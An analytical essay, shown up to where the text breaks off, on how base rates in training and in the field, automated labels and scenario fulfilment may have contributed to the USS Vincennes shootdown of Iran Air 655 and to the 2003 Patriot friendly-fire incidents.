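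Levari's group suggested that people who repeatedly answer "no" start to doubt their idea of what the target looks like. Feedback removes that doubt by confirming that most of the "no" answers were correct. When Wanyi Lyu and colleagues varied the feedback in a similar task in 2021, participants' criterion became stricter with feedback and looser without it.

Researchers have recently tested whether the same thing happens outside simple sorting tasks, with mixed results. Cox repeated his search for Ts with 98 people and no feedback. Misses no longer depended on prevalence, but false alarms were more common when Ts were rare, as expected under concept change. The result was weaker in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), where Lyu's group had experts and novices look for cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both experts and novices used a stricter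 criterion for calling a cell cancerous when such cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

The drift is therefore only a possibility for air defence. If it occurs, a crew on a long patrol without attacks could start to see threats in ambiguous tracks it would once have dismissed. This would produce the same mistake as hostile-heavy training, but the cause would be the lack of hostile tracks in the field. A false alarm late in a quiet deployment would fit either explanation.

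Crews get some feedback in the field. When an aircraft flies past without attacking, the crew learns afterwards that there was no need to engage it. After enough harmless traffic, a crew might discard the criterion it learned in the simulator. Carry-over from the simulator would then be most dangerous soon after the crew arrives, when it has seen little local traffic.

### Trained professionals

Professionals show the low-prevalence effect too, which suggests that it isn't just due to students and online volunteers being bad at searching. In a 2013 study that Kunar and colleagues describe, Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancers to the ordinary work of a screening service over six months. The readers missed more of these cancers than when cancers were common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares the radiologists with the volunteers who had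 looked for tools in 2005. In both groups, misses rose and false alarms fell when targets were rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which covers security professionals who check identity documents, finds that feedback on an uneven mix of genuine and fake documents shifts people's criterion.

In a well-known 2003 study, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had minimal effect on how well radiologists detected abnormalities. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which stays the same when an observer moves the criterion. Their finding therefore agrees with the rest of the research that sensitivity stays about the same, but it does not show whether the radiologists' criterion moved.

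Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift. Expertise may well increase sensitivity, but there is little reason to expect it to keep a missile crew from carrying over a criterion.

### Automated cues

Patriot crews judge tracks that software has already classified. Kunar and colleagues studied a comparable arrangement in medicine, in which volunteers searched mammograms for masses while a simulated computer aid marked suspicious areas. In one experiment, where the target was a single type of cancer, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the right place but missed a large proportion when the mark was wrong.

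In later experiments, volunteers looked for a range of cancerous and benign masses, which made it less clear what counted as a target. The aid's correct marks again reduced misses. Its incorrect marks increased both misses and false alarms, and people were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the marked area. The low-prevalence effect disappeared when people used the aid to look for these masses.

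Kunar and colleagues had predicted this pattern from what they call over-reliance, in which people let the computer's mark replace their own search. The false-alarm result is more worrying for air defence. A person may accept a harmless shape they would otherwise have rejected because the computer has marked it, and a Patriot operator might accept a "missile" label on a friendly jet for the same reason. The volunteers could inspect the tissue under the mark, but an operator sees a symbol and some readings produced by the same system, and so has less independent evidence for overruling it.

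### How a combat information centre differs

The experiments above used tools, bags, letters, cells and road scenes rather than aircraft tracks. Some differences between these tasks and work in a combat information centre make the findings harder to apply there.

Most laboratory tasks consist of separate trials that each require an answer, whereas a crew on watch monitors a continuous picture. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, had people watch 8 to 20 flickering disks for one that stayed faint for too long, and confirmed that people detect rare events less well than common ones. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports no effect of target frequency on false alarms. The paper suggests that some false alarms in ordinary experiments are guesses by unsure participants, who reason that most trials have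 contained a target, so this one probably does too. Participants in a continuous task don't have to answer trial by trial, so they have no need to guess in this way.

This is a serious objection to using laboratory results to explain mistaken shootdowns, because those shootdowns are false alarms. It is weaker once a crew has singled out a particular track, because that situation resembles a laboratory trial, unlike the hours before it. The aircraft is approaching, the crew must decide before it gets too close, and they can guess that it is hostile because most tracks like it have been.

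A laboratory participant also works alone and judges one image at a time, whereas a crew builds up its evidence over several minutes from instruments and voice reports. One sceptical officer could correct a colleague's loose criterion, but a mistaken report could also spread and appear to be confirmed as others repeat it. The participant risks only a wrong answer, while the crew may believe it is about to die. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the combined influence of expectation, time pressure and stress as underexplored.

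The experiments mostly vary how often targets appear while drawing the other items from the same set, so they do not test the effects of poor coverage.

Laboratory participants also judge hundreds of cases in an hour, so they have plenty of opportunity to learn how common targets are. In the 2007 study, the new criterion had to last only from one block of images to the next. A missile crew may go weeks or months between its last simulator session and its first real decision to fire, and these experiments did not test whether a criterion can last that long.

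## What had the Vincennes crew practised, and what traffic did it meet?

The Vincennes crew had little time to forget its training. The last exercise that U.S. Department of Defense investigators listed ended on 27 May 1988, 37 days before the crew shot down Flight 655. A readiness to fire could have lasted that long, but only if the exercises had taught it.

### Exercises before the Gulf

On 20 April 1988, the Navy ordered the Vincennes to leave a fleet exercise early and go to the Gulf. The ship sailed from San Diego five days later and trained again on the way.

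| Dates | Exercise | What the crew practised |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 February | Middle East exercise, simulating the escort of a convoy | Defence against Silkworm missiles, terrorist aircraft, terrorist boats and swimmers |
| 8–19 April | Fleet exercise, which the ship left early | Mass air strikes on the ship, Silkworm attacks, patrol-boat attacks, rules of engagement |
| 6–20 May | Three rules-of-engagement exercises | Interpreting the rules for the Gulf and responding correctly |
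| 9–12 May | Training off Subic Bay in the Philippines | A strike by 17 aircraft, Silkworm attacks, patrol boats by day and night, two missile firings, gunnery, directing friendly fighters |
| 21–24 May | Training with a carrier group in the Gulf of Oman | Air strikes, Silkworm attacks, working with friendly aircraft |

Silkworms are anti-ship missiles that Iran could launch from the shore of the Strait of Hormuz at a few minutes' notice. Apart from the rules of engagement and the work with friendly aircraft, every entry in the table is an attack on the ship or a firing drill. The table lists no practice in recognising civil aircraft.

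The three rules-of-engagement exercises are the most likely to have included an aircraft that the crew should have left alone, since the rules cover when to hold fire as well as when to shoot. But the investigators did not describe the situations the crew had to judge in these exercises.

Ships bound for the Gulf normally did two more Middle East exercises, off California and Hawaii. The Vincennes skipped both because it left in a hurry. If these exercises resembled the one in February, they would mainly have given the crew more practice against attackers, so skipping them would do little to explain the shootdown.

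### Attackers among ordinary traffic

The crew had practised with non-hostile aircraft present at least once, in the exercise on 9 May. Seventeen American aircraft played the attackers, ten from the Air Force and seven from the Marine Corps. The next day, the participants reconstructed the raid from the information on the ship's large screens and found that the crew had had to pick out the attackers from numerous other aircraft, including Air Force planes on a separate missile exercise and the normal traffic around Clark Air Base.

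The investigators did not say how many other aircraft there were. If there were 100, attackers made up about 15 per cent of the traffic. That share would have been 1 per cent if the crew had had 1,683 harmless aircraft on its screens.

How the crew told the aircraft apart matters more than how many there were. The crew relied mainly on IFF Mode IV, an encrypted military query, which works well when the harmless aircraft are American military aircraft that can answer it. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner could answer an American Mode IV query. In the Gulf, a missing reply was therefore equally likely from either (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it could not help the crew choose between them. The ordinary traffic near Clark presumably included airliners, but the investigators did not explain how the crew recognised those.

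### "What If?"

The crew also rehearsed informally during the month-long voyage by playing a traditional Navy game called "What If?", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach*. Sailors acted out responses to an Iranian patrol boat aiming its guns at them, a missile battery on shore locking its radar onto the ship, and a minefield. They paid little attention to how they would respond to an unidentified aircraft approaching inside an air lane but away from its centre, as Flight 655 later did.

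The newspaper traced this omission to how the Navy chose its scenarios. Most came from the reports of ships returning from the Gulf, so crews practised for what had already gone wrong. In 1987, ships preparing to escort tankers spent little time on mines, and the tanker Bridgeton hit one on the first escort mission. The Vincennes therefore trained hard on mines. Its crew also studied the frigate USS Stark, which failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft in 1987 and lost 37 men.

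Under this method, crews would rehearse a dangerous encounter with an airliner only after some ship had experienced one. The first documented conflict between an airliner and a ship of the Gulf task force came on 8 June 1988, more than six weeks after the Vincennes sailed. The frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and had a near miss with another civil aircraft.

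The crew may have practised with some civilian traffic. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, officials said that the crew's drills had included a hostile aircraft approaching through skies that also contained commercial flights. The newspaper published this before the Navy released its findings, and wrongly reported in the same article that Flight 655 was flying level, so its details may not be reliable. Even if the officials were right, the airliners were in the background and the approaching aircraft was hostile. A crew that repeated this drill would learn to expect airliners in the area, but also to expect an aircraft approaching the ship to be hostile. Unless instructors also ran versions in which the approaching aircraft was harmless, the base rate of hostile aircraft among those approaching the ship was 100 per cent.

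A recent captain of another Aegis cruiser told the newspaper that the Navy's preoccupation with a world war against the Soviet Union had not prepared sailors well for a place where possible attackers mingled with peaceful traffic. Fogarty's team wrote that the Navy had designed its equipment for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean.

Fogarty's team nevertheless judged the crew "adequately trained", and the captain and two of his senior officers testified that the ship was well prepared. The Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness ratings when it left for the Gulf. But the investigators recommended that crews who had to operate among airliners should train among them, for instance by having some target drones in missile exercises fly like airliners. They probably meant that the crew's training met the Navy's standards, but that those standards required too little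 practice of this kind.

No count of hostile and civil tracks in the crew's simulator training has turned up in the investigators' findings or the newspaper's two articles. The investigators' exhibits include the ship's training files and post-exercise reports, so the Navy may have the figures. Without them, the evidence indicates that the exercises were overwhelmingly about attacks, but it isn't enough to calculate the base rate.

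### Airliners and fighters over the southern Gulf

The real traffic is better documented. Eighteen civil air routes crossed the Gulf, and 12 of them ran through the southern Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, where the Vincennes was patrolling. Oman's air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in the week ending 13 July, or about 250 a day. That week came after the shootdown, so airlines may have changed their routes, and the ship's radar would not have picked up every flight. The investigators used a round figure of more than 1,000 commercial flights a week for the whole Gulf area.

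Iranian air attacks were rare by comparison. The last one on merchant shipping that the investigators could confirm was on 2 February 1988, when two F-4 fighters fired missiles at a tanker. On 18 April, during a day of fighting between American and Iranian forces, 11 F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas. If all 13 aircraft were hostile and 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf in each of the 21 weeks from early February to the end of June, there was one hostile Iranian aircraft for about every 1,600 commercial flights. This estimate leaves out Iraqi aircraft, which were also attacking ships in the Gulf, but it suggests that far fewer than 1 per cent of tracks in the southern Gulf were hostile.

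Flight 655 differed from the average track because it had just left Bandar Abbas and was flying south over the water. The investigators listed ten civil flights due to leave that airport on 3 July, but the list has only six different flight numbers, so some entries are probably successive stops by the same aircraft. Flight 655 was the only one due to leave before noon and the only one going abroad.

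Between 2 and 15 June, Iranian fighters flew 25 two-aircraft patrols, part of a marked increase in activity at Bandar Abbas. At least one F-14 moved there on 25 June, and F-14s then flew a patrol every day until 2 July. On 1 and 2 July, the patrol began at about 10.30 local time. Flight 655 took off at 10.17 on 3 July, so it was plausible that a track from that airfield at that hour was a fighter.

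The crew had good reason to expect Iranian fighters, but less reason to expect one to attack, since the investigators recorded no attack by any of the eight F-14 patrols. But the gun battle with the Iranian boats made an attack more likely, because Iranian fighters had also taken off during the fighting in April. Some F-4s did leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July, half an hour after Flight 655.

### What operations taught

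Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. They directed 125 of these challenges at Iranian military aircraft and only two at airliners. The figures cover the whole task force and do not show how many challenges the Vincennes crew made, but the destroyer USS Spruance made the most.

Crews challenged very few airliners in a month with more than 4,000 commercial flights, which suggests that they usually had no trouble ruling them out as threats. An airliner at cruising height that had come from a country not at war was fairly easy to recognise. As a result, crews got very little practice with airliners that looked suspicious. Of the 127 challenges to airliners or Iranian military aircraft, 98 per cent went to the military ones. A crew that learned from this experience would expect any aircraft worth challenging to be military.

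The standing order to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", including domestic airliners and transport aircraft as well as fighters, encouraged the same expectation. On 3 July, the crew also gave the label to an Iranian C-130 transport that took off a few minutes after Flight 655. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the label might have been enough to get the airliner shot down. He wrote that the crew would probably have acted the same way even if nobody had reported an F-14, because the captain had to treat a possible enemy as he would an F-14.

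Another order, from 1986, warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a boat or aircraft that behaved normally until the last moment. It mentioned non-military aircraft explicitly. If attackers imitate airliners, behaving like an airliner is weaker evidence of being harmless, so an innocent pilot can do less to reassure a crew.

The task force gave its ships much less information about airliners than about threats. It briefed new arrivals on civil traffic in general terms, without specific routes or timetables, and told crews to be wary of aircraft that departed from the normal pattern. It first sent out airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. The investigators listed warnings to the Vincennes on 18, 20, 26 and 30 June and on 1 and 2 July about Iranian aircraft or likely attacks.

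The crew had to learn the normal traffic pattern largely from what it saw. In the first half of June, the ship spent 13 days on patrol just west of the Strait of Hormuz. If the timetable was already in force, Flight 655 was due to leave Bandar Abbas on four of those days. The captain had come to believe that airliners flew exactly along the centre of their airway, and higher than Flight 655 did. He therefore thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off centre, although the airway was 20 miles wide. His idea of how harmless aircraft fly was too narrow, which is a problem of coverage.

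### Seven minutes on 3 July

That morning, Iranian boats fired at the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after them, and the Vincennes crossed into Iranian waters. The ships opened fire on the boats at 10.13 local time.

The captain had changed the crew's positions for the Gulf. He had put his best air-defence officer in the seat next to his as an adviser, which left an inexperienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator. The adviser also had to keep the admiral commanding the task force informed by radio about both the boats and the aircraft.

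The investigators reconstructed the next few minutes from the ship's computer tapes, its voice recordings and testimony:

- 10.17: The radar detects Flight 655 over the runway, 47 miles away and 900 feet up. An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy". The only other aircraft with an enemy label is an Iranian P-3 patrol plane, about 60 miles to the west.
- 10.18: The crew challenges the P-3. Its pilot replies that he is on a search mission and will stay clear.
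- 10.19: The crew sends its first warning to Flight 655 on the military distress frequency, addressing it as an "unidentified Iranian aircraft".
- 10.20: The identification supervisor reports a Mode II reply with the code that Iranian F-14s use, and announces a possible F-14. Another sailor tags the track "F-14" on the large screen. One of the ship's guns jams, and the ship turns so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fall from the desks.
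- 10.21: The adviser tells the admiral that an Iranian F-14 is 28 miles away and that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless it turns. The admiral agrees but tells him to warn it first. An officer jumps up and says it could be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to show that he has heard.
- 10.22: The aircraft comes within 20 miles, but the captain holds fire. A warning on the military frequency now addresses it as an "Iranian F-14".
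- 10.23: At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator begins to report that the aircraft is descending.
- 10.24: The captain turns the firing key. Two missiles leave the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner after another 21 seconds, eight miles away and at 13,500 feet.

Flight 655's silence may have looked more sinister because an Iranian military aircraft, the P-3, had just answered the Vincennes. But the ship's crew had called the P-3 by its type, while they addressed the airliner as an unknown aircraft or a fighter. An airline pilot who heard a warning to an F-14 would have had no reason to think it was meant for him.

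The identification supervisor checked the flight timetable when the track appeared, but it did not help. In *The Fog of War*, the naval historian Cox (2018) writes that the anti-air warfare coordinator also had a sailor check it and was told that no flight was due. Cox attributes this answer to the darkness in the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

The crew grew more certain during these minutes without gaining much evidence. The Mode II reply never appeared in the main Aegis system. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, which any aircraft can give. But by then the large screen showed an F-14, the adviser had reported an F-14 to the admiral, and people were hearing the same identification from several sources. These reports could all have come from one stray reply, so they were not independent evidence.

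The crew had trouble with the firing procedure despite all their practice against attackers. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for the post, repeatedly pressed "engage" without first selecting a missile. Another operator asked the system more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, but could not get one until the coordinator completed his part of the procedure.

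### The misread altitude

The ship's computers recorded Flight 655 climbing steadily until the missiles hit it. Several members of the crew remembered it descending.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude that a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

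One operator remembered the first and last of these figures, and two others gave the figures in between. Their early figures are too high and their later ones too low, so they show the aircraft diving when it was climbing.

The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The false altitude reports reached him in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was using every gap on the voice circuit to remind the senior officers about the aircraft during the gun battle, and was shouting by the end. His own display showed the aircraft climbing, as did the display in front of the captain's adviser, who passed on the reports without checking them.

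The investigators suggested the coordinator might have confused range with altitude on his display. He might also have called out only the range, which was falling as the aircraft approached, while others thought he meant altitude. Cox instead blames a reused track number, which he says led the crew to read the details of an American jet descending elsewhere. But the investigators found no such mix-up in the data the ships exchanged.

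Some of the crew's memories may date from after the missiles hit. The investigators concluded that one air controller, who remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, had seen the reading for the falling wreckage. Three people supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft had been descending before the launch, but the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

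Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The Chairman thought it unlikely that the altitude had determined the captain's decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. The general in charge of US Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

### Scenario fulfilment

The gap between the tapes and the testimony puzzled Fogarty, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had ended. Drawing on their advice, the investigators proposed that the crew had experienced scenario fulfilment, in which people who are sure what is happening distort or reject data that do not fit. They believed the Mode II report had convinced the tactical information coordinator that he was tracking an F-14. He then seemed to have altered the information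 he passed on "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

The investigators said only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Their explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it, and simply confusing range with altitude could have produced the same reports. Confusion alone doesn't explain why nobody corrected the reports, but the conviction that the aircraft was an F-14 could, as could a busy circuit and the lack of time.

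In scenario fulfilment, people misperceive the evidence itself, whereas a hostile-heavy training mix might lower their criterion, the amount of evidence they need to call a track hostile. In the signal detection model, the crew perceives a higher value of x for the track than the ship's sensors justify. Telling the captain the true share of hostile tracks would not have corrected a report that a climbing aircraft was diving.

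The two errors can still occur one after the other. If a crew expects an enemy, a single stray reply may convince it that a track is a fighter, and it may then misread whatever comes next.

The influences that the captain's adviser and the investigators named all came from events and warnings in the Gulf. The adviser admitted that several things had influenced his judgment: the warning about the 4 July weekend, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an earlier sighting of an F-14 that answered with the same code, the P-3 and the gun battle. The investigators listed 16 main reasons for the captain's decision to fire, which included the attack on the Stark but none of the exercises. The exercises could still have played a part in forming the crew's scenario, because people who carry over a criterion from practice may not notice that they are doing so.

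## What had Patriot crews practised, and what was in the sky over Iraq?

Sailors on the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter, but in both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the computer had labelled a friendly jet as a missile. The most important question about the crews' training is therefore whether it had taught them to doubt such a label. The Army's inquiries remain secret, so the public evidence comes from a British inquiry, from John Hawley, who read the American reports, and from short papers that the Army produced soon after the invasion.

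### Twelve years of missile drills

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles and trained its crews accordingly. In 2003 the Army Center for Lessons Learned prepared a briefing on recent friendly-fire incidents. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that, according to the briefing, tactical control officers, who run the battery's cabin, had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

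Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that crews practised fighting an air battle much as they practised setting up the battery, by repeating a routine until they had mastered it. His team had spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry reports, interviewing air defence staff and watching crews at work. Evaluators checked only whether crews performed the routines satisfactorily, so a crew that was good at drills could believe it was ready for combat. The Army's inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

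Hawley also reports that the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes the training in almost the same words. The two accounts are probably not independent, because the British and American investigators shared information.

Army air defence staff made similar complaints in September 2003. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper, reported that Patriot units concentrated so much on a formal qualification called Table VIII that it limited their ability to carry out their missions. It also found that soldiers knew very little about the tables of settings they loaded into the computer at the start, or how these affected the air battle. Crews with so little knowledge of the settings would have struggled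 to predict when the computer would be wrong.

### Friendly aircraft and false tracks in training

The British inquiry comes closest to describing what the drills left out. It found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, but that the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on the weapons Iraq was known to have or on identifying false alarms. The crew may have had some practice with false alarms, but evidently not much.

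Patriot crews did meet friendly aircraft in large exercises. According to the lessons briefing, too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region, partly because transponders jammed when too many units queried them at once. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot units mistakenly made simulated attacks on friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002.

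The Army therefore had realistic examples to train with, but Hawley found that it did not use them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information never reached operator training or the crews' written procedures. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

It is harder to establish what the simulator could show. Patriot has an embedded trainer, software that runs simulated battles on the crew's own consoles. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says that units trained mainly on this software, while most stand-alone simulators were in Army schools. A separate facility could connect a crew to the rest of its chain of command for more realistic practice, but its staff said that visiting crews often needed extensive remedial training before they could use it. Hawley's team concluded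 that the embedded trainer was unsuitable for developing expert judgment. The team made these observations after the war, but the embedded trainer was what crews had in their home units.

The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq, recommended upgrading the simulations so that crews could practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". This recommendation, which Hawley quotes from the board's classified report, implies that the existing simulations offered few such scenarios.

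Bertuccelli goes further, claiming that the console simulators did not train crews on false targets. The Army's lessons briefing would be an obvious source for this claim. Government Executive's account of the briefing quotes criticism of the crews' training, the transponders and the communications, but it doesn't mention simulators or any finding that crews had never practised the situations that led to the shootdowns. The claim may be true, but the published parts of the briefing do not confirm it.

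The evidence that crews practised mostly against missiles is strong, but none of these accounts gives the number of hostile and friendly tracks in a typical scenario. A drill can concentrate on missiles without a high base rate of hostile tracks, for instance if it shows ten missiles and a hundred friendly aircraft that the crew may ignore.

### The traffic over Iraq

The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary, counts 41,404 coalition sorties between 19 March and 18 April 2003. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, so this is nearly 1,400 flights a day for 30 days. Fighters made almost half of them. The total was higher because the count leaves out special operations flights, Army helicopters and some allied flights.

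Counts of the missiles Iraq launched differ. The Air Force counted 19 surface-to-surface missiles. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that recorded 23 launches, including one missile that destroyed itself shortly after launch. A US Central Command spokeswoman told Boese in April 2003 that Patriot units had destroyed nine ballistic missiles and had not fired at six others because of where they were going to land, a total of 15.

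No figure for Iraqi aircraft sorties has turned up. The U.S. Air Force estimated that Iraq had about 325 combat aircraft at the start and rated their overall capability as low. Its list of enemy responses includes anti-aircraft fire, surface-to-air missiles and surface-to-surface missiles, but no aircraft sorties. This suggests that Iraqi aircraft flew rarely or not at all, though the omission does not prove that none flew.

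The table shows how the hostile share changes with the number of hostile objects. The last row adds an invented figure of 100 Iraqi sorties.

| Hostile objects counted | Number | Coalition sorties for each one | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged | 9 | 4,600 | 0.02% |
| Air Force count of missile launches | 19 | 2,200 | 0.05% |
| Army count of missile launches | 23 | 1,800 | 0.06% |
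| Army count plus 100 Iraqi sorties | 123 | 340 | 0.3% |

The Defense Science Board used the count in the first row and rounded the ratio to 4,000 to 1. The hostile share in every row is well below the 1 per cent in the earlier worked example. A crew that had practised on a scenario with 80 per cent hostile tracks would need evidence about 18,400 times as strong to be equally sure that a track was hostile at the first row's ratio.

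Radar evidence can be strong enough to outweigh a low base rate. An object falling from a great height, faster than any aircraft can fly, is almost certainly a ballistic missile, even if such missiles are rare. The base rate matters most when a track is ambiguous or the computer has made an error.

Even among missiles, the hostile ones were a minority. The U.S. Air Force summary lists 802 Tomahawk cruise missiles and 408 HARM anti-radiation missiles, all of them American. Air Force space operations staff also detected and reported 48 ATACMS, the U.S. Army's ground-launched ballistic missiles. These missiles were flying towards Iraqi targets, so their direction should usually have distinguished them from Iraqi missiles.

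### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units engaged 11 tracks during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly jets, so 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. Hawley calls this rate unacceptable, and it prompted the general in charge of Army air defence to ask for Hawley's study.

The same two mistakes in 41,404 sorties give an error rate of 0.005 per cent, or one for every 20,700 flights. The rates differ so much because the lower one is the chance that a friendly flight ended in a Patriot shootdown, which is roughly a false-alarm rate, while the higher one is the chance that an engagement was a mistake.

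A trigger-happy crew has a low criterion, which would produce many false alarms. In the earlier example, the crew that kept its criterion from training called 38 per cent of non-hostile tracks hostile. At that rate, Patriot units would have fired on about 15,700 coalition flights. Even at the strict criterion of 3.30, at which the crew missed 90 per cent of attackers, the units would have fired on about 20 flights.

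A false-alarm rate of 0.005 per cent corresponds to a criterion of 3.90. To catch 90 per cent of missiles at that rate, the system and its crew together would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 5.2, compared with 2 in the example. That is plausible because a ballistic missile differs from an aircraft far more than a fighter differs from an airliner.

The 18 per cent also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot units had engaged 90 missiles and made the same two mistakes, only 2 per cent of engagements would have been wrong, although the crews would have been no more careful. The sample is also small, and two mistakes in 11 engagements are compatible with a long-run rate from about 2 to 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). So 18 per cent is not enough to show that crews were too ready to fire.

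The low error rate does not clear the crews either. Patriot had no role against aircraft, and few flights can have looked like a missile, so crews showed no particular restraint in leaving most of them alone. The fairest test is how often crews fired when the computer presented a friendly aircraft as a missile. They fired twice, which would be every time if there were only two such cases, but only 2% of the time if there were a hundred.

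The number of these cases is not public, but there were probably more than two. The U.S. Army information paper says that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan experienced "anomalies" that they did not report to one another, but it doesn't explain what the anomalies were. A crew in Kuwait could therefore have trusted a misleading label even if another site had already seen something similar.

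The Defense Science Board noted that a flight could pass within range of several batteries, each of which could misclassify it. With some 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there were potentially millions of chances for misclassification, so even a very unlikely fault could kill someone. Millions is an upper limit because the coalition's batteries were spread over eight countries (U.S. Army, 2004), and no single radar could cover them all.

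### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, two British Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02.48 local time, the pilot of the second aircraft, ZG710, had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet.

A Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew launched a PAC-2, an older Patriot missile. The target was an aircraft, and the missile killed both men on board.

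According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different points, such as when the track appeared and when the system recommended firing. A minute is long enough to query the aircraft again or ask a neighbouring unit about it, but in ten seconds a crew can do little except accept or reject the label.

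The British inquiry identified eight contributory factors, including the rules the computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. These rules were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available around the world, so an ordinary descent towards the airfield satisfied them. The investigators thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

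The Tornado's IFF had also failed. The ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode IV successfully before the engines started, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. They thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A Mode IV reply would have prevented the Tornado from being classified as a missile and engaged.

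The battery had a second way to recognise the aircraft, because every coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted Mode I code. But the battery had not loaded the codes, possibly because it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could only reach the headquarters by radio through a nearby battery. The investigators believed that a crew with a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

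The crew's drills to react quickly and engage early also contributed. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew nevertheless followed its rules, and the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause.

### The F-16

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, SpaceNews reported in 2005. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi surface-to-air missile site and fired on its radar. Nobody was hurt, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the aircraft. That account appeared before the military released any findings, so its details are uncertain.

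The battery did not fire, so this incident is not one of the 11 engagements. The Patriot system misidentified the jet, and the pilot misidentified the battery. The pilot had better reason to expect an enemy than the Patriot crews did. The U.S. Air Force counted 436 reports by coalition aircrews of active Iraqi surface-to-air missile radars during the campaign, and a friendly battery was not supposed to lock onto him. In the same war, therefore, the base rate of hostile aircraft could be low for a battery while the base rate of hostile radars was much higher for a pilot.

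### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two PAC-3 missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The PAC-3 is a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it.

The computer's error is harder to explain here than with the Tornado, since a fighter and a ballistic missile fly very differently. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close to one another might have picked up each other's radar signals. The computers could then have turned these signals into false targets and matched them to real aircraft nearby. He noted that two of the missiles made large changes of course to reach the jets, as though the crews had launched them at something else.

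John Pike, who directed the research group GlobalSecurity.org, added that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together and had not trained for it in peacetime. If Postol is right, crews in Iraq faced a kind of false track that their exercises could not have produced, however many friendly aircraft took part. But Postol had no access to the classified data, and the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

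### The Defense Science Board's findings

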